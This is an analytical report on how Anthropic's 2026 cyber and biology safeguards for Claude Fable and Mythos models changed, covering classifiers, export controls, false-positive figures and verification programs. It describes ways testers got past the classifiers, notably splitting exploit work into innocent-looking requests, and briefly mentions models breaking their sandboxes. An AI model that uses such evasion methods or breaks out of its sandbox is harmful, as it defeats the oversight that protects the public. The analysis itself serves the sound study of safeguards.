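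Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for security work only. The programme had about 50 recipients in April and 150 by early June, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Anthropic monitored these partners but did not block any of their requests. It classified their uses as prohibited, high-risk dual use or ordinary dual use. It planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones in later models on general release, so the limits on Fable 5 existed in outline two months before that model came out.

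Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as a way to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. This is a better reason to wait than the forest planner had, because the planner gains only information by waiting, while defenders can patch flaws that attackers would otherwise use. In the terms of the worked example, H shrinks during the delay.

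There is some evidence that this happened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. He said that over a year of work with successive Claude models, each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But he also said that the newest model had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities. Patching reduces the danger from the current model, but a better model then finds flaws that the last one missed.

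The head start was also temporary. According to SC Media, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models of this class, with fewer protections, within six to twelve months. If so, withholding the model for much longer would have prevented little, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. A comparable model may have arrived sooner than Anthropic predicted. According to the headline of *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI was saying by 1 September that its Astra model crossed a critical cyber threshold. That threshold is OpenAI's own, so the claim doesn't establish that Astra is as good as Anthropic's model. It also doesn't show that Astra had fewer protections, since Axios had reported in June that OpenAI, too, gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models.

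Anthropic said it would not make a general release until it had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. When it restated this condition in June, it did not specify a test that the safeguards had to pass. Outsiders could therefore see whether Anthropic thought it had met the condition, but could not check whether it had.

### Fable 5 and its fallback

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Glasswing partners the same model without the cyber safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

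Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a copy of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, describes how the cybersecurity screening works. A probe checks all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If an exchange appears related to cybersecurity, a separate language model trained for this purpose also checks it, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained the second model on harmful exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks it worried about most, and attacks generated by its own automated testers.

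When the system blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Opus 4.8 is also fairly good at hacking. The test ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far it gets towards a full exploit. The Decoder reported scores of 78% for Mythos 5, 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.8. Fable's classifiers therefore withheld the extra capability between 40% and 78%, while Opus 4.8's own, lighter safeguards had to limit the rest.

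Anthropic had never launched a model with so wide a safety margin, and it later wrote that it knew this would frustrate people. In the month before launch, it had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. That effort is part of the burden of a strict launch. It also suggests that T, the time until a developer can relax its safeguards, depends partly on how many people the developer assigns to the work.

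The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is an average over all users, most of whom do no computer security work, so it is little guide to how often security engineers were blocked. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, made a good case for accepting the classifiers. Users who complained about Fable were comparing it with an unrestricted Mythos, which nobody was going to sell them. Their real alternative was to use Opus 4.8 for every request, instead of in fewer than 5% of sessions. This argument shows that Anthropic was right to release Fable 5 as it was, but the later loosening suggests that it could have allowed more at launch.

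### How well the safeguards held in tests

In tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks. It complied with none of the single requests one outside partner sent for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, including some that used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. The main worry was a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The bounty had turned up none after more than 1,000 hours of work. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in brief initial testing. SC Media also reported that testers had found a handful of lesser jailbreaks.

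Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours doesn't firmly rule out one that skilled people would need 333 hours on average to find. They would still have about a 5% chance of missing it in that time. About forty attackers could put in 333 hours in one working day.

Anthropic wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks entirely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could notice them before anyone used them at scale. It needed records to do this, so it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who had previously been able to avoid such retention. It said the records would help it catch attacks spread over many requests and find false positives.

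### The June export-control order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which limit who may receive a technology. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

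The government acted after it learned of the report in which Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, write an exploit. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. It found that eight other models could write the same exploit. It also found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

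Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. The company said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The figure covers only this technique, not variations on it.

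The new classifier seems to have provided little protection. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped the request, a user of the Amazon technique would get much the same help as before.

Ordinary programmers had more of their harmless requests flagged. paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that many users thought Fable 5 had come back less intelligent. An outside tester took a day to show that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

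The government had a better case for the suspension than for the new classifier that followed. In June, it had a report that researchers had bypassed the safeguards of a new and very capable model, and the joint review of the evidence had not yet taken place. Anthropic had used the same logic of stopping first and testing afterwards in April. But the test results then favoured the model, and users still faced tighter restrictions than before. The public record doesn't show whether the government insisted on the classifier or whether the tests alone would have been enough to lift the suspension.

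### Four categories of cyber use

After the return, Anthropic published a much more detailed account of what Fable 5 was supposed to block. It divides cyber work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Blocked |
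| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allowed many requests, but blocked a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, patching, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allowed, apart from errors |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading security software, but blocks them because attackers use them so often and so harmfully. High-risk dual uses are the daily work of many security professionals. In a penetration test, for example, a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weak points. The tester asks for the same things a criminal would, and the only differences are who is asking and whether the owner has agreed. Anthropic therefore said it would block this category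 until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

Most unusually, Anthropic categorized vulnerability finding by what other models could do. If many widely available models can find a flaw, an attacker gains nothing from using Fable, but a defender gets a good tool for fixing it. If only Fable can find the flaw, an attacker could gain a lot. As rival models improve, work moves from the second row of the table to the third, so the limits loosen without Anthropic changing its policy. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks works the same way.

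The rule is sensible in principle but must have been very hard to enforce. The classifier has to judge a request to look for flaws in code before anyone knows what the model will find, and the request reads the same whether the flaw is obvious or one that only a top expert would notice. The developer can therefore only block most of these searches or allow most of them, and in July Anthropic still blocked a large share.

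### September: finding flaws but not exploiting them

Anthropic first loosened the limits on 21 August, when it let business customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product, scan their code with Mythos 5. Customers received a list of flaws and suggested patches but could not talk to the model. Anthropic argued that most of the danger comes from direct access, because it lets people steer the model towards harm. A customer who can only request a scan of their own code cannot ask for an exploit.

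From 1 September, the general public could use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The model still refused to search compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers. Penetration testing and writing exploits also remained off limits, and requests for them still went to an Opus model.

Anthropic says it drew the new line between source code and binaries because defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. There are exceptions, since attackers can read open-source code and honest researchers study binaries. But the new line is more practical than July's rule because a classifier can tell from a request whether it concerns source code or a binary.

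Anthropic had already allowed the same searches on Claude Opus 5, a less capable public model. Anthropic's tests suggest why allowing them on Fable 5.1 as well added little danger. The tests ran without safeguards, so the Mythos columns show what the model behind Fable could do.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model found a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
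| Attempts on that software that reached the highest grade of exploit | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Working exploits for an old version of Firefox, out of 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

All three models found flaws about equally often, but the Mythos models were far better at exploiting them. The uplift from a Mythos-class model therefore came almost entirely from writing exploits, which Anthropic continued to block. However, the flaw-finding test used software with known crashes, so it may not have contained enough of the deeply hidden flaws that a stronger model would be better at finding.

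A looser rule could also have made the remaining blocks easier to get around. In Anthropic's main internal test, an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the model and can go back and try again whenever the classifier stops it. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5. Outside testers at 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing they could turn into a weapon.

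Another outside group, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for publicly known flaws from Fable 5.1. It never got a working exploit from the model alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split the job into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, and didn't tell the model what the requests were for. Four of those ten produced a working exploit, each time because a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

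These results are reassuring about Fable 5.1 but less so about classifiers in general. A classifier that evaluates each conversation separately can't easily detect that ten innocent requests add up to an attack, and every kind of work a developer permits gives an attacker more pieces to choose from. Anthropic expects, without a test result to confirm it, that weaker models could have got comparable results unaided, which would make the pieces from Fable unimportant.

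### What the 60% figures measure

Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. It also tells users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. MacRumors (2026) merged the two claims and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer false positives.

The two quantities differ because interventions include correct blocks as well as mistakes. Both also depend on the rule, since a search for flaws that was forbidden in August became permitted in September. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the old safeguards stop 100 requests:

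| Requests stopped | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Still forbidden | 30 | 30 |
| Searches for flaws in source code | 40 | 0 |
| Routine coding | 30 | 28 |
| Total interventions | 100 | 58 |
| False positives under the new rule | 70 | 28 |

False positives fall by 60% when judged by the new rule, and interventions fall by 42%. Mistaken blocks of routine coding fall by only 7%, and that is the only row that reflects a more accurate classifier. A company with these numbers could announce a 60% improvement even though its classifier had hardly changed.

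Anthropic's real figures don't fit this example, because both were near 60%. If the number of correct blocks stayed constant, those blocks must have been a very small share of the total. Nearly everything the old cyber safeguards stopped in Claude Code would then have been work that Anthropic now considers harmless. Alternatively, the company may have described one measurement in two ways.

Anthropic said that the new permission accounts for part of the fall, but did not say how much. Other evidence suggests that the classifier itself also improved. Anthropic took a sample of cyber-related sessions from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as secure coding and fixing known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had. Both the old and new rules permitted these sessions, so the new permission does not explain the difference.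 In a separate test, the new classifiers caught every harmful request. The system card also compares the false positives with those at Fable 5's launch in June, before the stricter July classifier, so September's change did more than undo July's.

Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive work than Opus 5 did, because Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for the new model, which was better at hacking. One measure of the effect is Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model, scored 55.8%. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8 completed the tasks on which the cyber safeguards intervened. paddo attributes the gap of 5.1 percentage points to cyber safeguards affecting tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. Chance could explain some of the gap, but its direction is what one would expect, and it shows that the safeguards can worsen results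 for users who never ask about security.

### November: Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, one model with two levels of safeguards. But Pogorelec reports that in early testing across Anthropic's chat, programming and office products, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two areas account for nearly all blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have come from cybersecurity.

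This third 60% figure counts all cyber blocks, whether correct or mistaken, and measures the fall from September's already lower level. If the September and November falls applied to the same users, cyber interventions would be down to about 16% of their August level. This estimate is rough because the September figure covers only Claude Code, while the November figure covers three products.

Penetration testing and exploit generation remained blocked, and Pogorelec mentions no newly permitted kind of work. November's change therefore seems to have made the safeguard more precise without changing what it forbids. A drop in blocks can't confirm this on its own, because blocks also fall when a classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1.

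The same release weakened part of the case for September's rule. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already published, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. In July, Anthropic's high-risk category had included finding flaws that other available models can't.

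Fable 5.1 let anyone search source code for flaws. If Fable 5.2 does too, the public can now search with a model that finds some flaws no rival model does. Anthropic's answer, in its July post, is the long-standing view among security experts that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But an attacker who finds a flaw won't disclose it. The main protection is now the block on writing exploits, which means the attacker has to write one alone or with a weaker model.

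### What moved the line

The US government caused the only suspension and the only tightening of the limits. In both cases the evidence of danger was weak, and Anthropic's tests later contradicted it. The tightening was temporary, and by September false positives were below their level at launch. The government has had a more lasting effect on who may use the unrestricted model. Anthropic has expanded access to Mythos in consultation with officials, and in September only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

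Anthropic seems to have chosen what to work on based on customers' complaints. It presented Fable 5.1 as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards, and changed all three at once. Eligible customers could again use the model without Anthropic storing their data. A finding about hacking would not explain a lower price or a change in data storage, so the company was evidently trying to please customers. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 indicates that the company changed a separate safeguard, on work to develop AI models, even faster, within two days of launch.

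The test results explain where Anthropic drew the new line. It began allowing programmers to check their own code, a task in which its best model had no measurable advantage over Opus 5, and kept blocking penetration testing, in which the advantage was large. Complaints can't explain this choice, because penetration testers had as much reason to complain as the programmers did.

Although Anthropic already knew by the end of June that weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, it allowed such searches on Fable only in September. It probably needed part of that time to train and test a classifier that could separate permitted searches from forbidden ones. The public waited twelve weeks after the launch, close to the three months assumed in the worked example. More time and better classifiers may not be enough to unblock the remaining work, because a penetration tester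 and a criminal can send identical requests. Anthropic therefore lets security professionals apply for Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program, which checks who they are.

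## Biology limits on Claude, 2025 to 2026

Classifiers have the same difficulty with biologists as with penetration testers. Anthropic's limits on biology were narrow at first, became very broad in June 2026, and then narrowed, though they remained broader than at first.

| Date | Public model | What the safeguards blocked in biology |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | A small class of information useful for making biological weapons |
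| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Almost everything |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Professional research such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, plus a smaller safety margin |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | The same, while a first few verified scientists got a less restricted version |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 |

### A precaution for Claude Opus 4

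Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all of the company's models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 adds stronger barriers to misuse and better protection against theft of the model's weights. A model needs ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

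Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model was capable enough to require them, for reasons given in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. The tests did not settle whether it had crossed the ASL-3 capability threshold, and such tests take longer as models get closer to it. Anthropic also expected a later model to need the protections, and wanted to practice using them and find their faults before then.

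A developer that switches on a safeguard early also gets practice running it and learns to make fewer mistakes. The forest example leaves out this benefit of starting strict.

The ASL-3 measures against misuse used classifiers to block a limited range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic had concluded from talks with biosecurity experts that an attacker would mostly need help with long processes that often fail, and would have to come back with many questions. It therefore aimed to stop long chains of assistance, not to hide single well-known facts such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Organisations that passed Anthropic's checks could get exemptions from particular classifiers.

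The measures against theft included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. A large model's weights take up so much data that a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which would give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

When it announced the decision, Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. It does not appear to have done so for Opus 4 or any later model. The lower level still existed in February 2026, when Anthropic's risk report listed separate measures for ASL-2 and ASL-3 models. But by June 2026 the company was running the ASL-3 classifiers on all its recent frontier models.

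The policy makes it difficult to relax safeguards. It requires the stronger protections unless Anthropic has shown that a model is far enough below the threshold. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it was still hard to say with full confidence whether a model passed essentially the same threshold, now called CB-1. It said it would assume that Mythos 5 did unless it saw compelling evidence otherwise.

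This case is weak evidence of a ratchet, because each new frontier model gave Anthropic more reason to keep the protections. For example, on a test of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.22. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond to clear evidence that a model was below the threshold, so we can learn little from this case about r, the chance that a developer lifts a needless restriction.

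OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own. It treated the product as "High" risk in biology and chemistry under its safety framework, though it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. The next month it gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating, which it also applied to the models that followed that year. Both companies extended the precaution to their next model before anyone had settled whether the first one needed it.

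### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic calls its ASL-3 classifiers Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them using a set of rules that it calls a constitution. This is a different document from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The rules describe three groups of uses: those that are prohibited, those that might be acceptable but relate to the kind of attack Anthropic fears, and those that are clearly acceptable. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each group, and Anthropic trains a second language model on them.

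The method makes a classifier fairly easy to change. If the developer wants to permit something new, it edits the rules, generates new examples and trains again. It does not have to wait for real attackers or researchers to supply enough examples.

Anthropic has described two generations of these classifiers, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

| | First generation | Second generation |
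|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.38% more refusals in 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai | 0.05% of queries in production traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7% on top of the model's own | 3.5%, measured relative to the previous generation's system |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Held up against varied jailbreaks kept out of its training, including new strategies | Testers found no universal jailbreak that met the criterion below |

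In the first test, the classifiers caused about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, or one in 260. The second system refused one query in 2,000. This is clearly a large improvement, though not exactly eightfold, because the first figure counts conversations and the second counts queries. The second system also needs much less extra computing. If the previous system needed about as much as the one tested in 2025, the new one adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

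Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages, as Fable 5's cybersecurity screening also does. The second stage here is built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Checking in two stages also helps with false positives, because a false alarm from the first-stage probe leads only to a second check, not a refusal. The probe can therefore be oversensitive.

In the jailbreak test, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight questions that the system was supposed to block, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. No tester found one. This is good evidence against a single trick that unlocks everything, which the ASL-3 measures were meant to prevent, but testers may still have gotten useful answers to some of the questions. Before Opus 4 launched, Anthropic's bug bounty and other testing had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks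 against the earlier classifiers, which the company then fixed.

By January 2026, Anthropic had kept the restriction but greatly reduced its burden (c in the worked example). The remaining refusals mainly affect the few users who ask about pathogens.

### Why a narrow block no longer seemed enough

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 classifiers for Fable 5 but added much broader ones. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrower ASL-3 classifiers alone because it worried that well-resourced groups might use its models for highly dangerous biological research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

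Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to guard against a person with basic training who wants to make a known weapon. The new worry was a team of experts trying to develop a novel one. Such a team wants help with the ordinary steps of advanced research more than standard instructions, and a classifier built to catch weapons instructions will mostly let those requests through.

The launch post illustrates the second reason with a test on viral shells. The models had to predict which of 1,000 modified versions of a harmless virus, of a type used to deliver gene therapies, would still form a proper shell. The results were unpublished, so no model could have learned them in training. Mythos 5 did best of the models tested, and by reasoning alone it beat a simple use of a specialised protein model. This skill helps people design gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

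The launch post makes the result look more decisive than it is. According to the system card, every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the specialised model, including Opus 4.8, which was to answer the questions that Fable 5 could not. Mythos 5 differed from the others in its judgement. When testers supplied training data that could mislead, the other models did worse than they had without it, while Mythos 5 performed about the same. The test therefore supports the claim that the new model is more reliable at such work, but not that it passed a threshold its predecessors had not.

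Anthropic considered another exercise its strongest evidence. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models, and each pair designed a way to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the pairs included an expert on plant disease, and the other three included a general microbiologist. Two of the general pairs beat all three expert pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs had 16 hours, and independent graders estimated that plans like these would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools.

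The exercise had only six teams, and all of them had the model, so it can't show how far ahead the experts would have been without it. The estimate of 72.5 days also comes from graders' opinion rather than a comparison group. Still, the result is what one would expect if the model could substitute for scarce expertise, the ability Anthropic feared most.

Other tests showed weaknesses in Mythos 5. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, tended to choose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and continued with plans after identifying flaws in them. Five teams used it to plan a biological catastrophe in a trial, and every plan had critical gaps. Nobody tested the model's designs in a laboratory before launch.

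Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its next threshold, CB-2, which covers models that can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. It said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances. So the broad block, like the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, went further than the policy's thresholds required. This let Anthropic act on a reasonable worry without waiting for proof, but again no written threshold defined when the restriction should end.

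Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, makes the worry about experts more concrete. It covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of dual-use biological research, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists involved had got around regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their work. In May, one of them had asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus.

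A narrow weapons classifier is not built to stop requests for help with a grant application. But Anthropic was unsure what the scientists intended, and some of them may have been doing legitimate research from a country where Claude is unavailable. If so, the cases show how hard it is to judge intent more than how much danger the classifier had missed.

None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos. This is weak evidence about whether the broad block worked, because Fable 5 was public for only part of the period, and nobody could use it for 19 of those days. Anyone its classifiers blocked could also have continued with an Opus model.

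The broad block also has a gap against the most capable attackers. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state group making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unguarded model, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think such groups were currently prioritizing this. No classifier helps against someone who has the weights, so the block protects mainly against teams that have scientific expertise but lack a state's means of espionage.

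### Blocking almost all biology

Anthropic had three realistic options in June. It could launch Fable 5 with only the narrow classifiers, which it no longer trusted. It could delay the launch until it had a classifier that separated everyday biology from dangerous research, which it later said would have taken weeks or months. Or it could launch immediately and send nearly all biology requests, and most chemistry requests, to Opus 4.8.

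It chose the third option. The revised classifier arrived on 7 August, 59 days after launch, and the export-control order had taken Fable 5 offline for 19 of those days. If biology was the only reason to delay the model, launching with the broad block gave people without biology questions about 40 extra days with Fable 5. People with biology questions lost little, because a delay would also have left them with Opus 4.8.

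That comparison holds for people who used Claude's website or apps, but less well for those who had built Claude into their own software. Anthropic's main programming interface did not fall back to another model by default. It blocked the request and returned a reason, and a laboratory got no answer unless its developer had written code to retry with another model or switched on a setting that did so.

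Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Anthropic's own figure of under 5% of sessions is compatible with both results because it averages over all users.

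The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes the over-blocking as a running joke and reports that harmless requests sometimes stopped sessions in the middle of a task. A stopped session is more disruptive than one unanswered question, since the user may have to reconstruct the work that led up to it.

### The revision of 7 August

The revision followed the same steps as the original training. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules and described in detail which harmless uses the classifier should let through. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

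The last step, Anthropic says, was to verify that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research while allowing more harmless uses. Besides answering everyday questions about health and schoolwork, Fable 5 could now help health professionals with more clinical tasks. By then the fallback for biology was Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

In August, Anthropic described its 85% figure as a reduction in biology fallbacks across all its products. In September, it described the same improvement as the safeguards firing 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

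These are two different quantities. If 85% of all biology fallbacks disappeared, at most 15% of what the June classifier had stopped was professional research, and the rest was mostly schoolwork and health questions. If the figure covers only elementary and medical questions, it doesn't show how many researchers the classifier was stopping before or after the change. The second description is probably safer to rely on because it is narrower and came later.

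The announcement doesn't include a false-negative rate. "Generally" could mean that the classifier catches 99% or 90% of dual-use requests, a difference that matters a great deal for a safeguard against catastrophe. An 85% fall in fallbacks could occur in either case. It would be more useful to run the June and August classifiers on the same set of harmful and dual-use requests, some of them disguised, and publish the share that each one missed. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported in September that its new classifiers caught every harmful request in one test. It may have had an equivalent result for biology in August, but it gave the public only an assurance.

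The announcement also covers only biology. In June, Anthropic had rerouted most chemistry questions too. Its testers had rated the model's help with chemical weapons higher than its typical help with biological ones. Anthropic did not say whether chemistry students would see any change.

### What researchers still went without

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

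How much this hinders a researcher depends on how much better Fable's underlying model is than the model that answers instead. Anthropic's system card allows a rough comparison between Mythos 5, the same model without the relevant safeguards, and Opus 4.8, the fallback at launch.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in biological data that human experts had solved | 80.4% | 83.9% |
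| Puzzles that human experts had not solved | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Working out a molecule's function from its structure | 79.0% | 87.2% |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| Questions about patents | 68.8% | 79.8% |

The differences range from 3.5 to 11 percentage points. In cybersecurity, the same two models were 38 points apart on ExploitBench. Scores on different tests are not strictly comparable, but on these figures a biologist who got Opus instead of Fable lost much less capability than a security researcher did.

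The fallback deprives both honest researchers and attackers of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus. If that advantage is slight, the block does little to hinder research or prevent misuse. Anyone who argues that the block seriously harms science is therefore also implying that the unguarded model would greatly help a weapons programme.

These tests probably understate the advantage, because their tasks are bounded and have known answers. Anthropic reports larger effects in longer projects. It asked Mythos 5.1, the September version, to design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15% in typical protein design.

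Anthropic did not publish Opus's success rate alongside this result, so a researcher who gets the fallback could lose very little or a great deal. Opus is also useful for much scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports an experiment in which Opus 5 carried out an analytical chemistry task, as an example of how public models can take over the slow, routine parts of research. The block therefore seems to hurt researchers most in ambitious design work, where the new model's benefits and dangers are both greatest.

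### A gain in precision, and where it stops

The August revision can be read as both a change of policy and a more precise safeguard. Anthropic rewrote its rules to allow questions that it had deliberately blocked, which literally changed what it forbade. But it had never thought that a question about a blood test was dangerous. It had blocked such questions because its first classifier could not reliably separate them from the dangerous ones. Nor had it become less worried about the model, since it repeated in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

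The revision probably reduced fallbacks mainly by making the classifier more precise, because homework and lab results are fairly easy to tell apart from molecular design once someone has written down the difference. Some of the drop may instead have come from a smaller safety margin. Anthropic says that it moved the line for what triggers a fallback and that the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. The false-negative rate is missing, so it isn't possible to tell how much each change contributed.

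The ease of that first step also suggests the next one will be harder. As with penetration testing, better classifiers will probably not be enough for virology. To open professional research to the public, Anthropic would have to decide that its model's help is less dangerous than it feared. Anthropic had tied part of its cyber limits to what rival models can do, but the August announcement does not do this for the biology limits.

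Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable in biology than Mythos 5, though still short of the next threshold, and kept the same restrictions on research. It has exempted some users instead of relaxing the restrictions for everyone. In September it announced that it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for research.

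For everyone else, the limits kept loosening in small steps. The 40% fall that Pogorelec reported for Fable 5.2 and the 85% fall probably don't measure the same thing, because the later figure covers blocks of every kind and the earlier one may cover only elementary and medical questions. If they did, biology blocks would be down to about 9% of their June level.

As of December 2026, Anthropic has not announced that the public version may do professional research in virology, toxicology or molecular design. The limits on this version are therefore still much broader than those Anthropic placed on Opus 4, a far less capable model, in May 2025.

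## Lifting limits for verified users only

OpenAI and Anthropic have both started to check who a user is when a request's wording isn't enough to decide whether to help. Users who pass the check get a model that refuses less, while the public limit stays in place for everyone else. OpenAI has rebuilt its version, Trusted Access for Cyber, several times since February 2026, which leaves a fair record of who gained and lost access.

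### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

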